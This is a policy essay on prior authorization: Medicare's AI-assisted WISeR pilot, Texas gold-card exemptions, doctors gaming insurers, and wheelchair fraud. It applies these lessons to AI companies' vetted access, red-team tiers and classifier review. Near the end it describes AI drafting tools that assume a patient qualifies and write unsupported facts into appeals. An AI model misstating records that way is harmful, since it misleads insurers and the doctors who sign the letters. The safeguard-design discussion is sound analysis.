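In January 2026, CMS began a six-year test of wider prior authorization in traditional Medicare, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model (Congressional Record, 2026). To run it, CMS waived legal limits on prior authorization, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

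WISeR covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology firm uses AI or similar software, along with its own clinicians, to review a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. The list includes skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds, implanted stimulators and some non-opioid pain treatments. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year, partly because these services are a small share of Medicare spending.

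Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval in advance, and the firm should normally answer within three days, or two if the case is urgent. If the doctor goes ahead without asking, Medicare holds the bill while the firm examines the patient's records. The firm must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. From July 2026, doctors with a strong record of approvals could get an exemption.

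Before a firm refuses a request on medical grounds, one of its clinicians must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise. But to appeal formally, the provider must first deliver the care and have Medicare refuse the bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A patient whose doctor won't take that financial risk can't appeal.

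### How WISeR pays for denials

CMS pays the firms a share of the spending they avert. For a request refused in advance, the formula is approximately

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid when a patient in that area had the service. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps a firm from earning money for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier depends on how well the firm does on measures such as accuracy and speed.

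Suppose the benchmark is $10,000, the discount is 10% and the quality multiplier is 1. The firm earns $2,250 for a refusal that stands.

| What happens to the request | What the firm earns |
|---|---|
| The firm approves it | Nothing |
| The firm refuses it and nobody challenges the refusal | $2,250 |
| The firm refuses it, then approves a resubmission sent within 120 days | Nothing, and it bears the cost of a second review |
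| The firm refuses it, the doctor provides the care anyway and wins an appeal | Nothing, or CMS takes the payment back |

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the pilot's rules discourage wrong denials. A firm gets only one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for every extra review itself. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a firm's payments or remove it from the program for poor accuracy.

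Most of these safeguards depend on someone challenging the refusal. If doctors successfully challenge 60% of a firm's wrong denials, the firm still earns an average of $900 per wrong denial, minus the cost of the extra reviews. It would have earned nothing by approving those requests. If a doctor takes more than 120 days to resubmit, the resubmission counts as a new request, and its approval doesn't cancel the first payment. Only the audits can catch wrong denials that nobody challenges, and their effect depends largely on how many cases CMS checks and how heavily it penalizes mistakes.

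CMS has a reasonable motive for the formula, since a flat fee per review would give firms little reason to find waste. But Medicare has tried something similar with auditors who worked for contingency fees, and according to DLA Piper, their denials led to a large backlog of appeals.

### WISeR's first results

Technical problems delayed WISeR's start from January 1 to January 15. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures for Texas, where Cohere Health runs the reviews. The firm initially approved about 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the ones it had turned down. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 of those requests, or about 58%.

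The digital rights group EFF obtained internal records showing that firms missed the three-day target for a significant number of requests in the first few months. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a Washington State Hospital Association survey published by Senator Cantwell's office, hospitals reported that procedures once approved in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. Hospitals have a financial interest here because they lose money when procedures are delayed, but the internal records also show delays.

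In a June 2026 letter posted by Representative DelBene's office (2026), House members asked CMS for approval, refusal, appeal and timing figures for each state. The Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes their complaint that CMS had not released comprehensive data. Opponents in Congress have introduced a bill to ban the WISeR pilot, and Georgetown CHIR reports that a Government Accountability Office finding could allow Congress to repeal it.

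### Does a clinician's signature change the outcome?

California has long allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied because doctors signed the denials. Drozd wasn't persuaded, and noted that a doctor who allegedly spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software.

A newer California law, SB 1120, has applied the same principle to AI since January 2025. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers also may not use a tool that relies only on data about a group of patients, which would rule out using an average as a fixed limit. But the Minnesota ruling suggests that state laws like this one don't protect Medicare Advantage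 patients, because federal law overrides them. Those patients depend on the federal requirement that a qualified professional review each medical denial.

These cases suggest that whether a doctor's signature matters depends on what the signer does, though none of them isolates the signature's effect. Doctors signed PxDx denials in 1.2 seconds each, so they can't have corrected many mistakes. In Texas, physicians apparently reversed more than half of the initial refusals on review. They may have had new records, though, and the published figures don't separate reversals that corrected the software from those that followed the arrival of a missing document. Van Terheyden's second reviewer looked at his records and still upheld a bad denial, which the outside doctor, who had no ties to Cigna, reversed.

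An insurer could run a controlled test fairly easily by giving two groups of clinicians the same files and showing only one group the software's recommendations. If that group refused far more requests, the recommendations would be influencing decisions that the law expects clinicians to make for themselves.

### Pay, workload and human review at AI companies

A WISeR firm earns money when it refuses a request. At an AI company, the reviewer's incentives could favor approval or refusal. Sales staff would like large customers approved quickly. A security reviewer might get the blame if an approved user attacked a hospital, but few people would notice if the reviewer turned away an honest two-person firm. The reviewer could reasonably decide that refusing is safer, even without a bonus.

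OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore not judge reviewers by how many applications they close or what share they refuse. They could use blind re-reviews instead, counting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. If the companies hire contractors as reviewers, they should pay them the same for an approval as for a refusal.

Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who must close 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is not enough time to find a past client's phone number and call to confirm a test. A company that sets a target like that has in practice decided to rely on documents, whatever its written procedure requires.

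Human review is harder for individual prompts because there are too many for people to check every block. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin. If one in a thousand of 20 million users asked for a review each day, and each review took ten minutes, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. It makes more sense to let the classifier's decision stand for most prompts, check a random sample, and concentrate reviewers on users who are blocked repeatedly or who apply for vetted access. The company shouldn't describe the remaining blocks as reviewed by a person.

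When a company promises human review of a block, the reviewer should see the whole conversation, have the authority to reverse the decision, and write down a reason specific to the case. To test this, the company can secretly add to the queue 100 requests that it knows the classifier blocked by mistake. The review works if reviewers release 90 of them, but if they release only five, they are mostly repeating the classifier's decision.

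Insurance laws require human judgment for denials but not for approvals. Software can reasonably approve a lumbar scan alone, but a wrong approval could do far more damage in a tier that permits attack code, so a person should also approve a red team's access to it.

A reviewer also needs information that the software didn't have. If a penetration tester's prompt doesn't mention the client, a human reviewer can't tell whether the test is authorized any better than the classifier can. The reviewer has to be able to ask for the signed permission and check it with the client.

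## Texas gold cards: exempting doctors with a record of approvals

Reviewers would have more time for difficult requests if they could skip the ones they almost always approve. In 2021 the Texas Legislature tried this with HB 3459. The law exempts a doctor from prior authorization for a service if the insurer approved at least 90% of the doctor's recent requests for that service. Doctors call the exemption a gold card.

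### How the 2021 law worked

Doctors didn't have to apply. The insurer checked their records every six months and had five days to notify those who qualified. The state's insurance regulator also required at least five requests for the service during the six months, so a doctor with two approvals out of two didn't qualify.

An exemption covers one service at one insurer. The Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions* states that exemptions apply only to plans the state regulates. The doctor must still request preauthorization for patients in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid or plans that employers fund themselves. A radiologist who performs a scan ordered by an exempt doctor can rely on that doctor's exemption.

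The insurer can't later refuse to pay for an exempt service on medical grounds, unless the doctor deliberately misrepresented the service to get paid or largely failed to provide it. The insurer therefore has to pay for an unnecessary scan that an exempt doctor orders in good faith, and its main remedy is to end the exemption.

### Why so few doctors qualified

The Texas regulator testified in 2025 that only 3% of the state's providers had earned an exemption, MDedge reports. Ezequiel Silva, a San Antonio doctor, called the law's impact "underwhelming." Freer (2023), in *Patient Care Protected*, attributes the low figure to the minimum of five requests for each service code within six months. *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence review by the health research organization AcademyHealth, adds that doctors must qualify separately with each insurer.

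Suppose a doctor sends 40 requests in six months, spread evenly over four services and four insurers. Each insurer receives only two or three requests for each service. Even if the insurers approve all 40, the doctor earns no exemption. The 90% threshold is also harsh for doctors who barely reach the minimum of five requests, because a single refusal among five to nine requests puts them below it.

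Some doctors didn't know whether they were exempt. In the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law* (2023), the Houston neurologist William Gilmer complains that no insurer had contacted his practice about its status. Insurers don't have to notify doctors who send fewer than five requests for a service, so a doctor who hears nothing may have sent too few.

The 3% is a share of providers. The share of requests that no longer need review could be much higher, because doctors who often order a service are more likely to reach the minimum number of requests, and each exemption they earn removes more paperwork.

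Vermont's insurers had similar trouble finding doctors to exempt. The state required them to run gold card pilots, and Cigna's *HB 960 Gold Carding Pilot* (2023) reports that none of the participating providers met its criteria.

### The 2025 amendment

In 2025 the Texas Legislature extended the evaluation period to a year and wrote the five-request minimum into the law. Insurers must now count a doctor's requests under every plan that they or their affiliates issue or administer, including plans where the exemption doesn't apply. This helps doctors reach the minimum, but refusals under those other plans also count against them.

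Doctors can now also appeal when an insurer declines to exempt them. An independent reviewer rechecks the refused requests, and any that the insurer should have approved count as approvals. Without this right, an insurer could refuse a doctor an exemption because of requests it had wrongly denied.

The amendment took effect in September 2025, and the Texas Department of Insurance adopted its detailed rules in November 2026, according to the department's *Proposed and Adopted Rules for 2026* (2026). Insurers must report each year how many exemptions they grant, refuse and withdraw, and how the appeals turn out. In May, the department proposed that they also report how many doctors hold at least one exemption, which would replace the 3% figure with a regular count.

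### A neurologist's year

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas' *We’ve Reviewed Prior Authorization Exemptions* (2026) announced exemptions effective July 1, 2026, based on requests from May 2025 through April 2026. Suppose a neurologist sent the insurer these requests in that period.

| Service | Requests | Approved | Approval rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-back MRI | 20 | 19 | 95% | Exempt |
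| Brain MRI | 6 | 5 | 83% | Not exempt, can appeal |
| Neck MRI | 4 | 4 | 100% | Not exempt, too few requests |

Eight of the back scans were for patients whose employers fund their own plans and hire the insurer to run them. Those eight count toward the 95%, but the neurologist must still request approval before scanning such patients. If the neurologist appeals the brain MRI result and the independent reviewer decides that the refused scan was necessary, the approval rate for brain MRIs rises to six out of six and the neurologist gets the exemption.

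The insurer can withdraw an exemption only in January, and only in a year that begins at least 12 months after the evaluation period ended. It therefore can't withdraw the neurologist's exemption for back scans until January 2028, a year and a half after the exemption began.

The insurer can withdraw the exemption then only if it reviews a random sample of five to 20 claims and finds that fewer than 90% met its criteria. A Texas doctor in the same or a similar specialty must make that finding. The insurer must send the neurologist the sample results at least 25 days before the exemption ends. The neurologist can appeal directly to an independent reviewer, at the insurer's expense, and ask for a second random sample. The reviewer has 30 days to decide, and the exemption stays in force during the appeal. Even if the neurologist loses, the insurer can't reclaim money for earlier scans, and the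 neurologist can qualify again after another one-year evaluation.

Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas' *2026 Prior Authorization Exemption Renewal Results Now Available* (2026) describes a review of this kind that uses at least five randomly chosen claims. The sample size strongly affects a doctor's chance of keeping the exemption. The table shows this chance, assuming reviewers judge every claim correctly.

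| Share of the doctor's claims that meet the criteria | Five claims sampled | 20 claims sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% |

With five claims, nearly a quarter of very careful doctors would lose the exemption because of one bad claim, and a third of the careless ones would keep it. The larger sample makes both errors less common. The law lets the insurer choose any number from five to 20, so it can save work by reviewing fewer claims and accepting more errors of both kinds.

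### UnitedHealthcare's national program

In October 2024 UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth, started what it calls the first national gold card program. Its rules avoid some of the problems in Texas by pooling requests (UnitedHealthcare, 2025).

| | Texas, 2021 law | Texas since September 2025 | UnitedHealthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate needed | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Period | Six months | One year | Each of two consecutive years |
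| Minimum | Five | Five | Ten requests a year |
| What counts together | One service | One service, across all the insurer's plans | All eligible services |
| Whose record | The doctor or group making the requests | The doctor or group making the requests | The whole practice |

UnitedHealthcare still requires exempt practices to notify it before providing a service, but it doesn't ask for clinical information. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *How to check if your practice is eligible for UHC’s Gold Card*, practices start a notification the same way as an ordinary prior authorization request, and the system then indicates that nothing more is needed. Notification takes some of the doctor's time, but it lets the insurer see orders as they happen.

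Pooling makes it easier for a small practice to qualify, but a good record for one service can offset a bad one for another. Suppose a practice sends 90 requests for CT scans, all approved, and ten for an operation, of which the insurer approves four. Its overall rate is 94%, so if both services are eligible and the pattern holds for two years, the practice no longer needs approval for the operation. In Texas, it would still need approval because the rate for the operation is only 40%. UnitedHealthcare limits this risk by choosing which services are eligible.

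### Do exempt doctors order more?

Insurers argue that review makes doctors more careful. Blue Cross VT's *Follow Up Questions on Prior Authorization Testimony* (2024), written for Vermont lawmakers, calls this the "Sentinel Effect," meaning that people do better when they know someone is checking. If so, a doctor's approval rate under review is a poor guide to what the doctor will order without review.

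The best evidence that review reduces ordering comes from drug plans. Medicare assigns some low-income patients to plans at random, and only some plans restrict a given drug. AcademyHealth reports that patients were 26.8% less likely to get a drug if their plan restricted it. It adds that much of prior authorization's effect comes from requests that doctors never send, because they expect a refusal or lack time for the paperwork. A doctor might see 30 patients who could have a scan and request it only for the 20 with the strongest cases. The insurer approves all 20, but that record provides no information about the other ten, whom the doctor could scan once exempt.

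Medicare also tested prior authorization for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides, and spending on them fell by 77% compared with similar states without the requirement. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* found no sign of extra emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. But the test took place in the states with the highest use, and every ambulance company there faced review, so the effect would probably be much smaller among doctors whose requests insurers already approve nine times out of ten.

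Blue Cross VT measured more directly how ordering changed after an exemption, in a gold card pilot for advanced imaging. On average, participating doctors ordered more scans than in earlier years and more than doctors outside the pilot. Changes for individual doctors ranged from a 90% fall to a 600% rise. In one tier of the pilot, 65% of providers ordered more scans. The share in the other tier was 49%, about what chance would produce.

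These results support the insurers' argument only weakly. Blue Cross VT chose the participants for their records, so they already differed from other doctors. A 600% rise could mean going from one scan to seven. The insurer also didn't report whether the extra scans were necessary, and some may have been for patients who should have had one all along.

Two doctors' groups, Vermont Medical Society and HealthFirst (2024), cite a broader change in Vermont, where Medicaid ended prior authorization for services such as advanced imaging without a rise in use or costs. Blue Cross VT replies that commercial insurers pay many times more than Medicaid for the same services. Doctors could therefore have more reason to order extra scans for Blue Cross patients.

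MedCity News quotes Parker, an executive in the prior authorization industry, as having seen use and spending jump after a doctor gets a gold card. Companies that sell review software stand to gain from that conclusion. AcademyHealth found no study of how gold cards affect spending or patients' health. *From Gatekeeping to Audits*, by Sun, Alpert and Jeon, describes a project that compares prior authorization with exemptions and regular audits, but the summary gives no results.

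### Credentials and conduct in AI access

OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom to trust mainly by checking credentials, such as identity for Daybreak Blue and accreditations and certificates for Red Team Access. Some of this evidence reflects past work, but none of it shows how the applicant uses the model. Users' conduct mostly affects their access when it is bad, as when Anthropic withdraws access, but good conduct could also count in their favor. For example, a tester without a certificate could cite a year of responsible use of Defense Access when applying for Red Team Access.

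Anthropic should count a job toward the record only if someone has confirmed that the system's owner agreed to the test. Passing the classifiers isn't enough, because they can't check for permission.

Approval for one use also shouldn't carry over to another. A year of malware analysis is weak evidence of how someone will use a model that writes attack code, just as approved CT scans are weak evidence about surgery. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service a testing firm sells to clients, which resembles the Texas approach. Judging a whole red team by its combined record, as UnitedHealthcare does with medical practices, would be riskier because a new employee could get access based on colleagues' records.

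Requiring a track record favors large users. A bank with 75 testers could complete a minimum number of jobs in a week, while a two-person firm might need a year. In Texas, a doctor who falls short of the minimum can still order a scan by asking the insurer for approval first, so the minimum delays doctors but doesn't shut them out. AI companies should likewise let users qualify with either documents or a good record. They could also let users take a record from one company to another. Otherwise, a tester with a spotless year at Anthropic would have to start over at OpenAI.

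Exempt users would still need monitoring. A sample of 20 claims can expose a doctor who is often careless, but small random samples are poor at finding a user's rare attacks, just as they are at finding rare impostors. An intruder could also behave well for a year to earn the exemption. A good record should therefore reduce an approved user's paperwork, but classifiers and log checks should continue as before.

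The Texas rules for withdrawing an exemption are too slow for a tier that permits attack code. An AI company should be able to suspend a user immediately and review the case afterward. It could still copy the rest of the process by showing the user the evidence, having someone who wasn't involved in the original decision review it, and setting a date for reconsideration. The Daybreak user who lost access after OpenAI's technical error had no such process, and more than a month of normal use didn't help them when they reapplied.

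## Gaming by doctors and fraud by wheelchair suppliers

Doctors earn gold cards by getting requests approved, and a request can pass because the doctor knows what to write. Some doctors exaggerate a real patient's symptoms to meet the insurer's criteria. Criminals have set up supply companies to bill Medicare for power wheelchairs that patients didn't need. A rule that stops one group may have little effect on the other.

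### What doctors admitted

Freeman, Rathore and colleagues (1999), in *Lying for patients*, gave 169 internists six scenarios and asked whether they would deceive an insurer to get the treatment covered. The doctors came from eight metropolitan areas, four of which had a lot of managed care, where insurers restrict what doctors can order.

| Treatment in the scenario | Internists willing to deceive the insurer |
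|---|---|
| Heart bypass surgery | 57.7% |
| Surgery to restore blood flow in an artery | 56.2% |
| Intravenous pain medication and nutrition | 47.5% |
| Screening mammogram | 34.8% |
| Emergency psychiatric referral | 32.1% |
| Cosmetic nose surgery | 2.5% |

Most of these doctors cared about the truth, since almost none would lie to get a nose job covered, but they were willing to put their own view of medical need above the insurer's. Sometimes the insurer's rule was the problem. Daniel Sulmasy, one of the researchers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors in Study Back Lying to Aid HMO Patients* that Medicare didn't pay for routine mammograms for women over 50 in the early 1980s, so many doctors wrote down a diagnosis such as fibrocystic disease.

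*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia 2000) reports a 1998 survey that asked doctors what they had actually done, rather than whether they thought a lie would be acceptable. The survey was mailed to 1,124 practicing doctors chosen at random, and 720 replied. Of these, 39% said they had used at least one of three tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year. FPM's *Physicians sidestep health plan rules to help patients receive care* (2000) gives the breakdown: 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was to prevent an early discharge from the hospital, 24% had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10% had recorded symptoms the patient didn't have.

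Doctors who felt rushed during visits, or whose patients had asked them to deceive insurers, were more likely to use these tactics. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to use them. According to Relias Media's *MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28.5% of doctors surveyed thought gaming the system was necessary for good care, but only 15.3% called it ethical. These are self-reports about misconduct, so the true figures may be higher. They are also more than 25 years old.

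### Do harder appeals encourage deception?

A survey published in 2002 tested whether the appeals process affects doctors' honesty. Researchers wrote cases in which an insurer restricted care that the patient needed, and varied how long an appeal would take, how likely it was to succeed and how sick the patient was. They asked a random sample of 1,617 physicians how they would respond. Overall, 77% said they would appeal, 12% would accept the restriction and 11% would misrepresent the facts.

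The share of doctors who chose deception rose when the appeal was longer or less likely to succeed, though both effects were small but statistically significant. The patient's illness mattered much more. Among doctors who read about a patient with severe angina (chest pain from heart disease), a more burdensome appeal made them more likely to choose lying over appealing.

The survey asked doctors about imaginary patients, so it can't show how many would really lie. *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, a later analysis of Wynia's data, also found that the hassle of insurers' reviews contributed indirectly to gaming. An insurer that makes appeals slow to discourage weak requests may therefore get more false ones.

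Patients may approve of doctors deceiving insurers. In *Support for physician deception of insurance companies* (2003), 26% of 700 prospective jurors in Philadelphia said the doctor should misrepresent the patient's condition. Peter Ubel, one of the researchers, warned in UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* that insurers might clamp down harder in response, "triggering a vicious cycle."

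### Side effects that depended on the rules

An Israeli study examined doctors' records rather than surveying doctors. Leumit Health Services, a health plan, paid for a newer, more expensive class of blood pressure drugs mainly when patients had side effects from ACE inhibitors, an older class. The typical side effect is a cough, which no laboratory test can confirm. The plan phased out the requirement as cheap generic versions of the newer drugs arrived, ending it in 2011.

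*Revealed Opportunism* (Kahan, Waitman and Chinitz, 2016) followed 151,845 patients on ACE inhibitors over ten years. Among patients who had already taken the drugs for at least a year, doctors recorded 5.4 new reports of side effects per 1,000 patients in 2008 and 1.9 in 2012. The cough these drugs can cause normally appears within a few months, so a first report after a year is somewhat suspicious.

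Doctors may have invented some coughs while the rule was in force. They may also have stopped writing down real ones once the note no longer led to approval. The second explanation is plausible because the recorded rates were always far below the 1% to 39% found in clinical studies. Reports had also begun to level off or fall before the plan dropped its first requirement. In either case, the criteria affected what doctors recorded, and the plan used those records as evidence when applying the criteria.

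### How suppliers manufactured need

Medicare's spending on power wheelchairs more than quadrupled from 1999 to 2003, while its total spending grew about 11%, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *CMS's Program Safeguards Did Not Deter Growth in Spending for Power Wheelchairs* (2004). According to the Washington Post (2014), criminals posed as medical supply companies and billed Medicare, which often paid without checking first. Before the scheme spread, doctors had usually prescribed these chairs for serious conditions such as multiple sclerosis.

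HeraldNet's *Wheelchair scams expose Medicare's weak defenses* (2014), which reprints the Post's reporting, describes one small office in Los Angeles. A paid recruiter phoned in an older person's name, birth date and Medicare number. An employee then called Medicare to ask whether it had ever bought that person a power wheelchair. If it hadn't, the office sent the patient to a doctor who would prescribe one. So the fraudsters used Medicare's records to find out which bills it was likely to pay.

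Other suppliers billed for chairs they never delivered, or delivered cheaper models than they billed for, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wheelchair scams exploit Medicare fraud risks, but what's next?*. Medicare spent $8.2 billion on power wheelchairs and scooters for 2.7 million people between 1999 and 2014, and officials couldn't estimate how much of it had gone to criminals.

Suppliers didn't always need a corrupt doctor to get an unnecessary wheelchair ordered. An early HHS OIG report found that the only form doctors had to complete when ordering a wheelchair didn't list Medicare's coverage rules. In HeraldNet's *Most power wheelchairs in Medicare unnecessary, U.S. report finds*, 81-year-old Marvin Rosen of Florida says he wanted an $800 replacement for his scooter. A supplier talked him into a $4,500 power wheelchair, and his doctor signed the order. The wheelchair was too big to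 fit through his doorways.

The inspector general later reviewed a random sample of 375 wheelchairs that Medicare had paid for in the first half of 2007. HHS OIG's *Most Power Wheelchairs in the Medicare Program Did Not Meet Medical Necessity* concludes from the suppliers' files that 9% were unnecessary and that another 52% had too little documentation to judge. The reviewers checked the remaining claims against the prescribing doctors' records, which failed to support 78% of them, usually because the doctor's notes had too little detail and less often because they contradicted the supplier's files.

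The trade magazine Mobility Management published the industry's objections in *Washington Post Story on PMD Fraud Confounds Industry* (Watanabe, 2014), which replied that the Post had rehashed old schemes by people who entered the business to steal. That is a fair defense of honest suppliers, but it also implies that thieves could easily become Medicare suppliers.

### Spending after prior authorization

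In September 2012 CMS began requiring prior authorization for power wheelchairs and scooters in seven states, including California, Florida and Texas. The supplier had to send the doctor's notes and other documents to a Medicare contractor before billing. The contractor had ten business days to decide, and the supplier could resubmit a refused request as often as it liked. CMS added 12 states in October 2014.

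GAO's *CMS Should Take Actions to Continue Prior Authorization Efforts to Reduce Spending* (2018) estimates that this program and three similar ones saved up to $1.1 billion through March 2017 in the states where the rules applied, including about $600 million on wheelchairs and scooters. The estimate rises to $1.9 billion if it also includes the fall in spending in other states as savings from the wheelchair program. GAO assumed that without the rules, spending would have stayed at its average for the previous six months.

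That assumption is generous. CMS's *Medicare Prior Authorization of Power Mobility Devices Demonstration Status Update* (2018) shows that spending collapsed everywhere.

| States | Monthly spending, September 2012 | Monthly spending, April 2018 | Change in spending | Change in patients receiving a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven original states | $11.5 million | $1.8 million | −84% | −62.5% |
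| Twelve states added in 2014 | $10.4 million | $1.8 million | −83% | −70.4% |
| States without the rule | $9.7 million | $2.0 million | −79% | −74.0% |

If spending in the seven original states had fallen only as fast as in the states without the rule, it would have been about $2.4 million in April 2018, not much more than the actual $1.8 million. But the table probably understates the program's effect, because it starts with the first month of the rule and so misses any immediate drop. GAO's estimate for the seven states works out to savings of almost $11 million a month, so spending there must have been well above $11.5 million a month before the program started.

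CMS argues that national suppliers improved their billing in every state after working under the rule in some of them. This is plausible, since a national company would probably train all its staff the same way. But Medicare was also removing ineligible suppliers, and in 2011 it began awarding equipment contracts by competitive bidding and stopped buying standard power wheelchairs outright at the start of a patient's use. CMS told GAO that prior authorization had probably played a large role, but it had no method for separating that effect from those of the other reforms.

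### Ambulance rides and lawsuits

Research on ambulances gives cleaner evidence. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on regular ambulance rides to and from dialysis between 2003 and 2017, many of them for patients who didn't qualify. Prior authorization and fraud lawsuits reached different places at different times, so *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason and others, 2025) compares places they had reached with places where nothing had changed yet.

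Spending fell 68% as soon as prior authorization took effect, according to the Gies College of Business (2026). The University of Utah's *Regulate before or litigate after* found that criminal cases cut monthly rides by 24% and billing by 19%, but civil suits had no measurable effect. The researchers estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had introduced prior authorization in 2003 instead of 2014. The earlier evaluation of the ambulance program found no sign of extra emergency visits.

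Prior authorization probably works so well here because the fraud depends on Medicare paying claims before checking them. A lawsuit may come years after the owners have spent the money, while prior authorization requires the doctor's notes before the first payment. For goods and services that attract organized fraud, advance review clearly works better than relying on later prosecution, and critics of prior authorization need to account for that.

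### Patients who needed a wheelchair

Suppliers requested wheelchairs and scooters for more than 230,000 patients, and the contractors refused about 53% of the requests. CMS wrote that the patients didn't qualify "based on the documentation submitted," but a patient with poor paperwork may still need a wheelchair. The Center for Medicare Advocacy notes that CMS attributed 92% of improper payments for medical equipment to insufficient documentation. Some suppliers told GAO that they spent three to seven weeks collecting records from doctors. The doctors had little reason to hurry, because only the supplier lost money if Medicare refused.

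CMS told GAO that it had found no harm to patients' access, and its 2013 update reported no complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a housebound person may not know whom to call. The number of patients who received a device is more reassuring, because it fell less in the seven original states than in states without prior authorization. Prior authorization therefore probably didn't cut off more people than Medicare's other reforms did, but some of the people it refused may still have needed a chair. CMS could have checked by sending a physical therapist to the homes of a random sample of them.

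Honest suppliers saw advantages too. According to Mobility Management, before prior authorization reached most suppliers, some had stopped providing chairs that patients needed because they risked having to repay Medicare after an audit. With advance approval, a supplier could be fairly confident of payment before it delivered the chair. Several suppliers asked CMS to expand the program. In 2018 CMS replaced the trial with a permanent nationwide requirement covering 31 more types of device.

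### Requests and appeals written by AI

In 2025 and 2026 doctors and patients increasingly used AI to write requests and appeals. A chatbot can read an insurer's criteria and a patient's records and produce a fluent letter in minutes. Counterforce Health, a startup in North Carolina, offers patients a free tool that drafts appeals. Most denials go unchallenged, partly because appeals take time to write, so these tools could help many people whom insurers have wrongly refused.

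Programs that write appeal letters also make the wording of a letter less informative. A carefully argued appeal used to suggest that a doctor cared enough about the case to spend an hour on it. A letter that a program writes in a minute doesn't, although its facts may be just as true. If easier letter writing leads to appeals in weaker cases, overturn rates may also fall without any change in how well insurers decide.

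AI can also misstate a case without anyone intending to lie. When the Korean researchers gave AI models files that lacked a necessary fact, the models often assumed that the patient qualified. A drafting tool with the same tendency might write that a patient had completed physical therapy when the records didn't mention it. The doctor who signs the letter is responsible for it but may be too rushed to notice the error.

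Insurers also use AI, including systems like Anterior's that read requests and recommend approval. If one program writes a letter to satisfy the criteria and another checks whether it does, their agreement is weak evidence about the patient. Insurers would do better to decide from the original records, such as the therapist's dated visit notes, and use the letter as a guide to them. They shouldn't penalize a letter just because AI wrote it, since an honest patient may have no other help writing one.

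### Exaggeration and impersonation

An honest doctor may learn which facts an insurer wants and put them first, which isn't gaming if the patient's need is real. Contractors initially approved 28% of first requests for regular ambulance rides, but 66% two years later. Some of the contractors' officials credited better paperwork, though dishonest companies may also have dropped out.

A doctor who exaggerates is usually describing a real patient who may well need the treatment. The criminals behind the wheelchair schemes only pretended to be medical suppliers, and they often invented the need they described. A check that works well against one group can work badly against the other.

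| Check | Doctor who exaggerates | Impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the requester | Weak, because the doctor writes the record | Stops careless ones; others forge papers or pay a doctor to sign |
| Visit to the business | Useless, because the practice is real | Can expose an empty office or a shop without stock |
| Matching against someone else's records | Can expose treatment that never happened, but not exaggerated pain | Strong, unless the other party is in on the fraud |
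| Later audits | Can reveal patterns and deter | Weak if the business has closed, though an audit can stop further payments |

Documents are more useful than the table might suggest if the reviewer asks for them before paying and they come from someone other than the supplier. Reviewers found much more wrong with the 2007 wheelchair claims once they had read the doctors' notes. HHS OIG therefore recommended checking sources other than the supplier, and CMS agreed.

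From 2011 to 2015, Medicare's checks on the businesses themselves led it to deny or reject more than 23,000 new applications from providers and suppliers of all kinds, and to deactivate or revoke over 703,000 existing registrations. Many of those registrations were probably dormant, so the total doesn't show how many were fraudulent.

Audits work best on people who expect to stay in business. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, found that a large Medicare audit program saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it cost, mostly because providers changed their behavior afterward, and found no evidence of harm to patients' health. The threat of an audit does little to deter someone who plans to close the company within a year.

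Some reforms can even help fraudulent suppliers. NBER's *Price Competition and Fraud Among Medicare Equipment Suppliers* reports that Medicare's competitive bidding shifted spending toward fraudulent firms. The likely reason is that a company that doesn't deliver what it bills for can survive on lower prices than one that does.

### Stated purpose and conduct in AI access

If an AI company relies on how applicants describe their work, applicants will likewise learn which descriptions get approved. Suppose that at first reviewers accept the descriptions of 60% of honest applicants and 20% of impostors, so an honest applicant is three times as likely to pass. Once both groups know what reviewers look for, the figures might be 98% and 95%, and the descriptions would barely help reviewers tell the groups apart. The honest applicants still rejected would mostly be newcomers who described their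 work in their own words.

Companies should still ask applicants why they want access. Reviewers can then check the claims in the answer, and the company can compare it with what the user later does. But reviewers shouldn't refuse an applicant over phrasing or treat a plausible description as proof. Relying on plausible descriptions would have given little protection against the users Anthropic cut off for concealing the purpose of their biology work.

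The doctors' surveys also suggest that a security tester who is refused access has a motive to overstate their experience if they think the rule is unreasonable and cannot appeal. Warnings about false statements may not deter them, since doctors who feared prosecution gamed the rules as often as others. A quick review by a second person would give honest applicants a better option, although the 2002 survey suggests that the effect would be modest.

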